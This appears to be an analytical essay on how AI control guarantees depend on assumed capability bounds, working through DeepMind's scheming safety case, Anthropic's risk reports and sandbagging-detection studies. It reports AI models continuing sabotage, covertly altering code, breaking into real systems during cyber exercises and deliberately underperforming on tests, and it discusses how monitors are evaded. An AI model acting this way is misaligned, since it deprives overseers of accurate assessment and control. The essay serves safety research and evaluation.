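# How AI control guarantees depend on what the model is assumed to be unable to do

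## What a capability-bounded guarantee says

AI control is the part of AI safety that deals with models that may have harmful aims. It uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage such a model could do. A monitor is a person, program or second AI model that reviews the first model's actions or reasoning and can raise an alarm. Developers make a control guarantee, which is a claim that these measures keep harm below a stated level even if the model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Nearly every such guarantee assumes an upper limit on what the model can do, called the capability bound.

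The usual setting is a company that uses its own models as agents to carry out long tasks, such as writing and testing code, with access to the company's systems. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported in August 2026 that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI also run agents internally. All four companies took part in a pilot assessment of misalignment risk by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, which led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

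Nobody can yet rule out that such an agent is misaligned. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests whether models continue sabotage that is already under way. They did so in 7% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for Opus 4.7. In simulated high-stakes work, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues observed frontier models covertly changing code. Even a clean record would not settle the question, because misalignment does not always show in behavior. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a computation inside the model that could influence the output even when the output looks harmless. The developer therefore relies on monitors and restrictions, and has to say how much they can withstand.

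### The parts of the sentence

Without its detail, the guarantee comes down to this:

> For every adversary with capability at most *c*, under conditions *E*, the probability of harm is at most *p*.

The adversary is the misaligned model, which is assumed to be trying to cause the harm. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, compares a misaligned model inside a government agency to a human insider who leaks, steals or sabotages. The comparison fits because an AI agent, like an employee, already has legitimate access.

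The words "for every" make this a worst-case claim. The account of control in *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) likewise assumes that the untrusted models and users pursue their best available strategy for causing a catastrophe. Average results don't support such a claim, because a monitor might catch 99 of 100 randomly drawn attempts and still miss the one kind a competent adversary would choose.

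For control purposes, the most important ability for *c* to limit is covert capability, a model's ability to secretly undermine the oversight that people use to assess and restrain it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, covers several components of this ability under separate headings, including opaque reasoning (reasoning that leaves no readable trace), secret keeping, and careful and decisive action. A model could be good at one of these and poor at another, so "at most *c*" is shorthand for a list of limits.

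The conditions *E* are what the argument assumes about the setting, such as which systems the agent can reach, which of its actions the monitors see, and whether the monitors are switched on. Clymer and colleagues require every control argument to include the condition that the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are secure, since a thief could run the model without the restrictions. Conditions are also part of the definition of a safety case, the document in which such a guarantee normally appears. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given context of operation".

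The guarantee must also specify the harm and the probability *p*. Clymer and colleagues wrote of catastrophes of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable probability. That figure applies to a deployment window, the period during which the system runs in the stated setting. Without a stated window, the figure means little, because a 0.1% risk each month comes to roughly 1.2% over a year.

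Real guarantees are seldom stated in this form, but one can usually find the parts. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks down an argument by Google DeepMind about scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals the developers did not intend. One claim in the argument is that AI agents under human-designed oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm without "top human-level stealth". The oversight is the condition and the level of stealth is the bound. The claim gives no value for *p*, but "cannot" implies that it is zero.

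### Above the bound

The guarantee covers only adversaries with capability up to *c*. Suppose two developers each have safeguards that keep the probability of harm under 0.1% for all such adversaries. Against a slightly more capable adversary, the probability rises to 0.2% with the first developer's safeguards and to 90% with the second's. Both developers can still truthfully publish identical guarantees.

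This matters as soon as there is some doubt about the bound. Say a developer is 95% confident that the model's capability is no higher than *c*. For the other 5% the guarantee supplies no figure, so the most anyone can conclude from it is that harm has a probability of at most 1. If the model is misaligned, the ceiling on the risk is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5.1%, some fifty times the advertised 0.1%. Better safeguards below the bound hardly help. Cutting *p* by a factor of ten, to 0.01%, brings the ceiling down only to 5.01%. The true risk may be far lower, but to show that, the developer needs evidence about what happens above *c*.

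Few safeguards would support a guarantee that holds against every adversary, with no bound on capability. Refusing to run the model works against any model, but it also produces no code. Once the agent does useful work, a person or a system has to judge that work, and their ability to do so is limited. Clymer and colleagues expected control to become difficult at this point. A red team, the group that plays the adversary in tests, has real advantages over a moderately capable model because it knows the countermeasures and can try repeatedly. A model with superhuman output might come up with evasion plans that the red team never considered, and its ordinary work might be more than people can easily check. The researchers added that such a model may not be free to spend all its computing power on evasion, but they were unsure how much this would help.

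How well monitors work also depends on how much of the adversary's planning they cover. METR (2026) reported that a researcher standing in for an AI model defeated Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort, but judged that current models would find this very hard. METR reasoned that nobody had monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming, and that monitors covering those too would have caught the researcher almost immediately. That reasoning would not apply to a model that could do the same planning without leaving a readable trace.

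### Cannot, would be stopped, would not try

A developer can call a model safe because it cannot do the harm, because something would stop it, or because it would not try. In March 2024, Clymer and colleagues called these grounds inability, control and trustworthiness. They also described a fourth for later, deference to credible AI advisers. They illustrated the first three with the theft of a diamond. An infant who can't walk will not steal the diamond, however badly people guard it. A robber in jail might steal it if he were free. Some people would leave it alone because they are committed to obeying the law.

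Clymer and colleagues expected developers to start with arguments from inability and move on to others as models improved, since a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities as well. Control arguments mostly still depend on claims about inability. The standard control argument, as they wrote it, is that the measures impose restrictions and that the models and users are incapable of evading them, "applying the same structure of argument from inability".

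A control argument follows almost the same steps as an inability argument. The red team designs proxy tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous act. The model fails them, even after fine-tuning (extra training meant to teach it to pass). The developer argues that this training would have revealed the ability if the model had it, that the model will not acquire it during the deployment window, and that the red team is about as good at thinking up strategies as the adversary would be. A control argument is meant to show that the model cannot get past the safeguards, whereas an inability argument is meant to show that it cannot cause the harm itself.

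DeepMind bases its claim about what a model cannot do on experience with people. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, the argument starts from the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause unacceptable harm. It then treats oversight as equally effective on AI agents and human stealth as equivalent to AI stealth. Each of these steps needs its own evidence. Stealth may also be the wrong ability to bound. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that a model without stealth could still do severe harm if the people around it went along with what it was doing.

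The claim that a model "would not try" also depends, less visibly, on a claim about what it cannot do. The evidence for good aims comes from tests and from watching the model at work, and a sufficiently capable misaligned model could make both unreliable. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore supplements its claims about the model's aims with a claim that the model cannot undermine the alignment assessment, the set of tests that examine those aims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks developers to establish four things, among them that a model never attempted subversion during internal deployment and that they would detect subversive reasoning. A developer who could not detect such reasoning would have no way to know about the attempts.

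Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, puts the dependence at the front. Its first claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation it lists is that they might have stronger ones than Anthropic believes. Anthropic also concedes, as thezvi notes, that many of the other claims fail if the first is false. (thezvi thought the first claim probably true for now, while doubting the value of the evidence for it.)

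### A wrong bound and a wrong condition

A guarantee can also fail when its bound on the model's capabilities is correct. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the isolation had held. They could have happened even if nobody had underestimated the models' ability to escape from a closed network, because the network was open. In a separate incident at UK AISI, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a false belief about the connection can't explain what it did.

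The same kind of error occurred in Anthropic's safeguards against misuse, where the worry is harmful users. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that was still open when Anthropic published its February 2026 risk report, which did not cover the company's human feedback platforms. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Staff who read a sample of the conversations found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps of this kind were now more likely.

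A false condition is often easier to repair than a false bound. Conditions are facts about the setup, so an engineer can check them directly, for example by seeing whether a cable is connected or a filter is running. If a condition turns out to be false, the developer can often correct the setup and keep the rest of the argument. Developers can check the bound on the model's capabilities only by testing the model, and a misaligned model might fail those tests on purpose. If the bound is wrong, every claim that relies on it is wrong too.

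Some conditions are actually capability claims. For example, "the network is closed" is an ordinary condition if the agent has no means of opening the network, but it is part of the capability bound if the network stays closed only because the agent isn't skilled enough to open it. In that case, any doubt about *c* is also doubt about whether the network is closed. One test is whether the condition would stay true whatever the adversary did.

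The wording of a guarantee can also omit its conditions. The headline claim of DeepMind's safety case was that an "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the reasoning behind this claim concerned one internal deployment setting. The headline doesn't mention that setting, so someone who read only the headline might apply it to a public release.

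### The work a bound requires

Anyone setting or judging a capability bound *c* first has to state which abilities it covers, up to what level, under which conditions, and which other claims depend on it. The next steps are to measure the model, with enough effort to bring out its best performance, and to leave a margin between the measured level and the level the safeguards can withstand. One can then compute how far off the bound may be before the guarantee fails, which engineers draw as a robustness curve, and how many safeguards may fail together, which statisticians would call a breakdown point. Testers should check these calculations by setting the safeguards against adversaries stronger than *c*. Once the model is in use, somebody has to watch for signs that it has passed the bound.

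The last task is to report the bound and what follows if it is wrong. Outsiders may have little other information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could weigh only the evidence in it.

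## Stating the bound and tracing what rests on it

A capability bound is useful only if someone other than its author can tell whether a given model exceeds it. Naming an ability is not enough for that. The author also has to give a threshold, the system and setting that the bound covers, the period for which it holds, and an observation that would refute it. Here is an invented example:

> Model X, with tools T and permissions P, cannot get a harmful change past code review on the company's internal platform in more than 5% of attempts. The claim expires on March 1, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions or review process change. A success rate above 5% in a red-team exercise refutes it.

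(A real statement would also fix the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so one success in ten proves little.)

The threshold here is a success rate. A developer can also compare the model with people, but must then specify which people and what task they are doing. The system matters because an agent with tools, memory and a record of earlier work may be able to do things the model alone can't, so *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* ties its claims to a model version, a permission set and a scaffold (the software that turns a model into an agent).

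Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) is a good precedent for stating the period covered. It described the risk as of early summer 2025, using evidence gathered mostly up to August 20, and set conditions for covering later models. Claude Opus 4.1 met those conditions, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. An expiry date also guards against changes that make monitors less effective. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. The miss rate (the share of harmful attempts that go undetected) measured on last year's model may therefore be too low for this year's.

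The observation that would refute a claim is easy to leave out, and without it the claim can look stronger than it is. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* inherited from Google DeepMind the assumption that oversight works as well on AI agents as on human staff. This was hard to disprove because nobody had quantified it and there were no relevant measurements. The paper says "an argument that cannot fail isn't helping the case" and treats the difficulty as a reason to drop the assumption.

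### DeepMind's two abilities

That assumption comes from a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2025. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. In outline, as the reviewers reconstruct it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the argument runs:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both top human-level stealth and situational awareness.
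2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.
3. Therefore Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind divided it into three components: knowing facts about language models and how companies train, deploy and oversee them; being able to use those facts to pursue an objective; and seeking new information about where the model is running and who is watching.

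The logic is valid because a model that lacks either ability can't cause harm that requires both. The developer doesn't need to know which one is missing, so two uncertain findings can support a more confident conclusion. Suppose that tests leave a developer 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the developer can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one.

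Now suppose that either ability alone is enough for severe harm. A model with poor stealth might cause it by knowing exactly which system to target, and a very stealthy model might cause it while knowing little about its own circumstances. The developer would now have to show that the model lacks both abilities, and the same test results would support that with only 81% confidence, down from 99%.

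The 99% may also be too high because DeepMind tested both abilities with proxy tasks, and a model that deliberately underperformed on one set would presumably do so on the other. In the worst case, if one result is wrong then so is the other, and the developer can be only 90% sure.

The argument is weakest if a model could cause severe harm without stealth or awareness, because no test of those abilities can rule out that possibility.

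### What the reviewers found

The external reviewers looked for such routes. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, using Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety arguments. Each first read the case alone. Together they then checked its scope and logic, modeled the system, and worked out how it could lead to severe harm. They also listed defeaters, which are specific doubts that would break a step of the argument if true. To counter the confirmation bias of people who write a safety case, the reviewers deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe. DeepMind clarified its main claim for them at the start and had a chance to comment on a draft.

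Their two clearest counterexamples are accidents. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. Neither accident required anyone to hide anything, and the reviewers attributed the damage to privileged access combined with a lapse in ordinary controls.

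Some of the examples are weaker than others. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers chose their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. Accidents also prove that a bad change can get through, but we can't infer from them how often a saboteur of ordinary skill could get one through.

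Even so, one example is enough to damage the argument, because one of its premises is that people under default oversight *cannot* cause severe harm. DeepMind could weaken the premise to a claim about probability, for instance that such events are rare in companies with a certain kind of oversight, but it would then need data. The reviewers found no formal threat modeling, case studies or empirical evidence behind the premise, only an analogy with human employees. They also judged that the sources DeepMind cited on situational awareness supported the idea that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not the claim that a "basic" level is the minimum for severe harm.

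Much of what a usable bound should contain was also missing. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" might mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* points out that "basic situational awareness" is vague enough that testers could design or interpret their tests to get the result they want.

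The case also had no stated period of validity. The nearest thing was a rule in DeepMind's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the capability levels that concern it. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach those levels either. The reviewers saw a basic difficulty in that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind is working to improve abilities that its argument depends on the model lacking. They wanted the case to specify what observed behavior would invalidate it.

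In fairness to DeepMind, it listed defeaters in its own paper and judged that the case would still hold in the near future. It argued that companies have historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging them or taking them over, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill to do either. In other work, it had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale and said that society should decide what counts. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they were unsure whether DeepMind had used it for one or had meant it only as research. They praised the paper's openness and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

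That last distinction seems to me to settle most of the disagreement.

The paper succeeded as research because it was explicit enough for outsiders to find the weak premise. But it doesn't justify deployment, because its argument fails at step 1 however well the model's test results hold up.

### What depends on Anthropic's first claim

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report rests on eight numbered claims, and Claim 1 is the limit on covert capabilities. In Anthropic's earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, the comparable claim came third and concerned only the alignment assessment.

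Anthropic distinguishes known misalignment from two severe kinds that may exist without being known. Pervasive misalignment affects the model's behavior across a wide range of inputs, while context-dependent misalignment appears only with particular inputs. For each of the three kinds, the risk is roughly the product of how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do if nothing stopped it, and how likely the safeguards are to fail. The later claims supply these factors, and most of those claims use Claim 1.

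| Later claim, in brief | Where Claim 1 comes in |
|---|---|
| 2. Known misalignment would do little harm | Anthropic has seen no covert misalignment and treats this as evidence that the known problems are limited |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Training, testing and experience with earlier models would have revealed it |
| 4. Unknown severe context-dependent misalignment would do little harm | Similar evidence, though weaker because the behavior is rarer; models also can't yet carry out every step that a catastrophe requires |
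| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitors would catch at least one of several attempts |
| 6. Safeguards have a somewhat better than even chance against pervasive misalignment | The same monitors have to catch a model that is misaligned almost everywhere |
| 7. The threat modeling is sufficient | For each pathway to harm, the harm is unlikely or Anthropic would detect it in time |
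| 8. Deliberately engineered misalignment poses little risk | Less dependent: a saboteur would struggle to hide the tampering, and few people have a motive |

Claim 3 is the most vulnerable. Anthropic supports it with experience with earlier models, experiments in which it trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of the training process, and the alignment assessment. Each of these relies to some extent on the idea that Anthropic would have noticed a problem, so if models are better at hiding problems than Anthropic believes, all four weaken together.

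Claim 6 can't make up for this, because Anthropic is not confident that it could contain a pervasively misaligned model and relies mainly on such a model being unlikely. Events can also change the overall risk rating. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

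A reader can find which claims in a safety case depend on the bound by checking whether each claim would still be believable if the model could hide from its overseers. Those that would not be believable need new values when the bound changes.

### A bound that enters twice

Ratings such as "low" and "very unlikely" conceal how strongly the result depends on the bound, so it helps to put in numbers. The ones below are invented. Suppose that before any testing a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned, and that the tests then turn up no warning signs. If a misaligned model would have shown signs with probability 95%, Bayes' rule gives the remaining chance of misalignment as

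(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95) ≈ 0.26%.

If it would have shown signs with probability only 50%, the remaining chance is

(0.05 × 0.50) / (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95) ≈ 2.6%.

To do harm, the misaligned model must then get past the monitors in deployment. A model that is good at hiding from tests is probably also good at hiding from monitors, so we assume the same miss rate for both.

| Miss rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean record | Chance of undetected harm |
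|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.26% | 0.013% |
| 20% | 1.0% | 0.21% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 5% | 5% |

When the miss rate *m* rises tenfold, from 5% to 50%, the risk rises about a hundredfold, from roughly 1 in 7,600 to 1 in 78, because *m* enters the calculation twice. For small *m*, the risk is close to 0.053 × *m*². An analyst who corrected only the figure for the monitors would get 0.13%, which is about ten times too low.

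For simplicity, the example assumes that an aligned model never shows warning signs and that a misaligned one always makes exactly one harmful attempt, which does harm if the monitors miss it and none if they catch it. Allowing for false alarms changes the result little. If 20% of aligned models also showed signs, a clean record at the 5% miss rate would leave a 0.33% chance of misalignment instead of 0.26%. A model that seldom attempts harm is harder to assess, because it does less damage but also gives testers less to find.

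The assumption that the tests and monitors fail independently matters much more. In the calculation, the monitors are just as likely to catch a misaligned model that has already passed the tests. At the other extreme, if every misaligned model that gets past the tests also gets past the monitors, the risk is the figure in the middle column, 0.26% or 2.6%. A tenfold rise in the miss rate then raises the risk only tenfold, but from a starting point twenty times higher. The true risk presumably lies between these extremes, and a single broad ability to undermine oversight, the subject of Anthropic's Claim 1, would push it toward the worse one.

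Repeated attempts can make the result even more sensitive to the miss rate. Anthropic argues that a model would probably have to try several times to cause reversible harm, and that catching one attempt would let staff limit the damage. If a model needs five attempts and the monitors' chances of catching each one are independent, all five go unnoticed about 3 times in 10 million at a miss rate of 5%, and about 3 times in 100 at a miss rate of 50%. A tenfold error in the miss rate therefore becomes a 100,000-fold error in the chance that all five go unnoticed. If all five attempts exploit the same blind spot, the need for repetition adds no protection. It also adds none against irreversible harm, where the first missed attempt may be enough. Anthropic argues that case separately.

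### Safeguards that do not use the bound

A developer can instead design safeguards that would work even if the model were far more capable than its tests suggest. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tries this approach on RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants to write its product code with an agent built on Gemini 2.5. Four researchers spent twelve weeks playing the company's experts and decision-makers.

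The researchers first tried to reuse DeepMind's safety case. It didn't fit because DeepMind had assumed Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model. The researchers concluded that what DeepMind had presented as an inability case was arguably a control case. DeepMind was also concerned with severe harm, so its threshold was far too high for RobotCorp, which counted any death, more than one casualty or a loss above $10 million as unacceptable. In any case, the researchers expect arguments from inability to stop working for the most capable models.

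Their replacement assumes that the agent is misaligned, programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, and knows the whole review process. The code checks cover every change, run on systems that the agent cannot alter, and use several tools with different blind spots. They examine the agent's changes both individually and together. As a backstop, the robots have physical limits that software can't override, such as a cap on the force of a robot arm, which hold however well the agent programs.

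This removes the need to trust the model's test scores. Even if the agent underperformed on a capability test, the code checks would be just as strong, because they examine the code it actually writes. Any update to the model, scaffold or permissions triggers a new validation. Until the agent passes, it may propose changes but not merge them into the product.

In return, the safeguards must be much more reliable. RobotCorp's target is a probability of unacceptable harm below 1 in 10,000 over three months, of which scheming may contribute 1 in 40,000. Suppose the agent makes one harmful attempt, the code checks miss 1 such attempt in 100, and the two layers fail independently. The physical limits must then fail no more than 1 time in 400. RobotCorp also gives up the reduction in risk from the earlier example, where the low prior chance of misalignment and the clean record together cut the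 risk by a factor of about 380 before any monitoring.

The design is still mostly a plan. The researchers had yet to gather the evidence for the new controls or derive the figure of 1 in 10,000, and at least one of the checks has no standard precedent for setting a target. They therefore changed the question from whether to deploy the agent to whether to fund further work on the controls. Even for that smaller decision, they had not weighed the cost of the controls against the gain in productivity, or accounted for work interrupted by a guard's false alarms.

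The guarantee also still depends to some extent on the agent's capabilities. The agent may be a better programmer than anyone at RobotCorp, but the researchers assume that it cannot write to the systems that check its code. Unless permissions prevent this whatever the agent tries, the researchers are again assuming a limit on what it can do. The rate at which the checks catch harmful code also has to be estimated from red-team exercises, and the agent may be more skilled than the red team.

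The physical limits avoid this problem, but they work better for robots than for an AI company whose main worry is sabotaged research. Research has no obvious equivalent to a cap on force, so the company's argument still depends on a bound on what the model can do.

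## Measuring the model to set the bound

When a model completes a task in a test, the tester knows that it can do at least that much. A failure is less informative, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or other tools, or might have failed on purpose. A test therefore directly establishes only a lower limit on ability. A capability bound needs an upper limit, and inferring one from a test requires assuming that the test tasks resemble the ones that matter, that elicitation (the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance) was good enough, and that the model was trying.

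### What a run of failures proves

Suppose for now that all of this holds, and that the model fails every one of *n* independent trials. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make the run less likely still. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

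which is 4.9% for 60 trials and 1.0% for 300. (Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer.) Take the invented claim from the last section, that a model gets harmful changes past code review in no more than 5% of attempts. Supporting it would take at least 59 failures in a row. A limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000. One success among 300 trials raises the limit from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Repeated trials on the same task are rarely independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A tester might run 10 tasks 30 times each and see 300 failures. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, those are only 10 independent results, and the upper limit on the model's success rate is 26% instead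 of 1.0%.

The figure applies to a single attempt and only to the tasks, prompts, tools and effort used in the test. The 5% accounts only for sampling error. More trials reduce that error, but they don't correct for a model that isn't trying, which will fail 3,000 trials as easily as 60.

### Wrong tasks and weak elicitation

Test tasks can overstate or understate what a model can do. METR's software tasks are self-contained, and a program can check the result. Agents do worse on messier work, so a score on these tasks tends to overstate what a model could do in a real job. That is the safer error when setting an upper limit on a model's ability. A test that is harder than the harmful task it stands in for is more dangerous, because a model may fail the test and still be able to do the harm.

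Testers can reduce this problem by making the test more like deployment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its general capability index. This approach can't cover behavior that is unsafe to stage. A tester can ask a model to sabotage a mock research project, but the mock project will differ from a real one in ways that might matter, and the model may notice the differences.

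Weak elicitation is the more ordinary problem. METR deals with it by running a new model on a small development set of tasks, where staff choose the scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model on the larger test set, six times per task. Afterwards they check whether the model ran out of its text budget and whether it got any of its scores by cheating. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

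Prompt optimization, trying many prompts and keeping the best, catches failures caused by a misunderstanding or an awkward instruction. It misses abilities that none of those prompts bring out. Fine-tuning can bring out some of these because it changes the model itself, but it needs training examples of the right kind.

A third check is to compare the score with the trend across models. If a new model scores well below what its predecessors and its own other abilities would suggest, testers have a reason to recheck the score. This check depends on the earlier scores being accurate, and it is less reliable when ability really does jump. Anthropic judged the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview to be larger than the steps between previous releases. The trend was therefore a weaker guide than usual for Mythos Preview, and a wrong bound would also have mattered more.

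### Underperformance on purpose

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, and testers have no reliable way to detect it. The most thorough trial so far is a contest run largely by UK AISI and reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). It set two teams of three or four people against each other. The red team prepared five models. It trained two of them, called Cedar and Oak, to score below their ability unless the input contained a hidden password, which let the researchers confirm that the ability was still there. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of test and Oak only on computer-security puzzles. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as switching languages while reasoning, to attract false accusations.

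In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers among five models by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model correctly, while calling all five honest would have got three right. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and named Cedar, a sandbagger, as the only model fit to deploy.

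In the second phase, the blue team got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer raised its scores sharply, and the team caught it. The final score was still only two of five, partly because the team ran out of time before it could train Oak on the security puzzles. Later analysis suggests that the same method would have exposed Oak there.

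Training on one correct demonstration was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers, but the demonstration had to come from the relevant test. This training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the blue team couldn't treat a rise as proof that a model had been holding back.

An investigator cares a great deal whether training uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one, but this matters much less for setting a bound, which requires the model's best score regardless of what kept the score down before. If the training taught an honest model something new, the resulting limit is only a little too high. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training on the test task as a short-term remedy, though they don't consider detection solved.

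The remedy requires someone who can write a correct demonstration, which gets harder as the tasks approach the limit of what people can do. It may also have worked unusually well here because all the tests had clear right answers and the red team had directly trained the models to underperform unless given a password. That kind of underperformance may be easier to undo than sandbagging that comes from a model's own goals. The researchers did not try to estimate a detection rate, since they had only ten models (five more were used in a practice game) and one blue team.

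Asking a model whether it is sandbagging works badly. *Did you lie?* (2026) put yes/no questions about sandbagging to various models, and the ordinary Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to sandbagging on 3 of 11 questions, while a smaller Llama model did so on 6 of 11. A detector with this many false alarms is of little use on its own. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better in the auditing game. They indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests, but the odd habits of honest models also set them off. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), probes vary from model to model and generalize poorly from one type of deception to another.

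Another idea comes from forensic neuropsychology, where examiners test whether people are faking an impairment. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing, and will get 15 or fewer only about once in 100 tries. A much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this test to small language models instructed to underperform. The models favored certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the right answers, and Llama-3-8B chose E or F 58% of the time. That preference is itself a clue that a model is underperforming on purpose, and *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) shuffled the options to see whether it followed the letter or the content. But a more sophisticated model could imitate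 a normal spread of answers, as noted in the same paper.

The most encouraging result comes from *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which found that every model that underperformed showed a sign of it in its written reasoning. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with reasoning from an ordinary run, the models nearly always answered correctly. So reading a model's reasoning helps detect underperformance when the model has to work out in words how to fail. It would not have helped in the auditing game, because Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform directly, without working out how.

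Testers can also check whether a model *would* sandbag, which is easier than checking whether it just did. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test that uses harmless questions the model has already answered correctly. The testers tell the model that the questions stand in for a dangerous-capability test, and that a high score will lead to changes that stop it from pursuing its goal. Since the model's true ability on these questions is known, a drop in its score shows that it is willing to sandbag, but not how much any particular score in a real assessment understates its ability.

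### What Anthropic measured in Claude Mythos Preview

In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to derive a limit on the model's abilities from tests like these. It conceded at the start that the model might be capable of every task the update's risk scenarios require, given enough computing time, no monitoring and the chance to fail and try again. The limit therefore covers only whether Mythos Preview could do such tasks covertly and without practice, or could undermine the alignment assessment.

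Anthropic tested three kinds of ability. For opaque reasoning, it compared the model's performance on mathematics problems with and without written reasoning, and found that the model could handle much longer problems with written reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt performance, which suggests that the model was not storing information in the exact wording. However, because of a technical error, the code that assigned rewards had access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and Anthropic does not know whether this changed how the model reasons. For secret keeping, it used two tests in which the model has a hidden side task and one in which an investigator tries to extract a password. For careful and decisive action, it tested whether the model could recognize a good opportunity and whether it could act at a chosen low rate.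 On the tests of covert action, Mythos Preview did better than earlier models in some cases and worse in others, and its success rates remained low.

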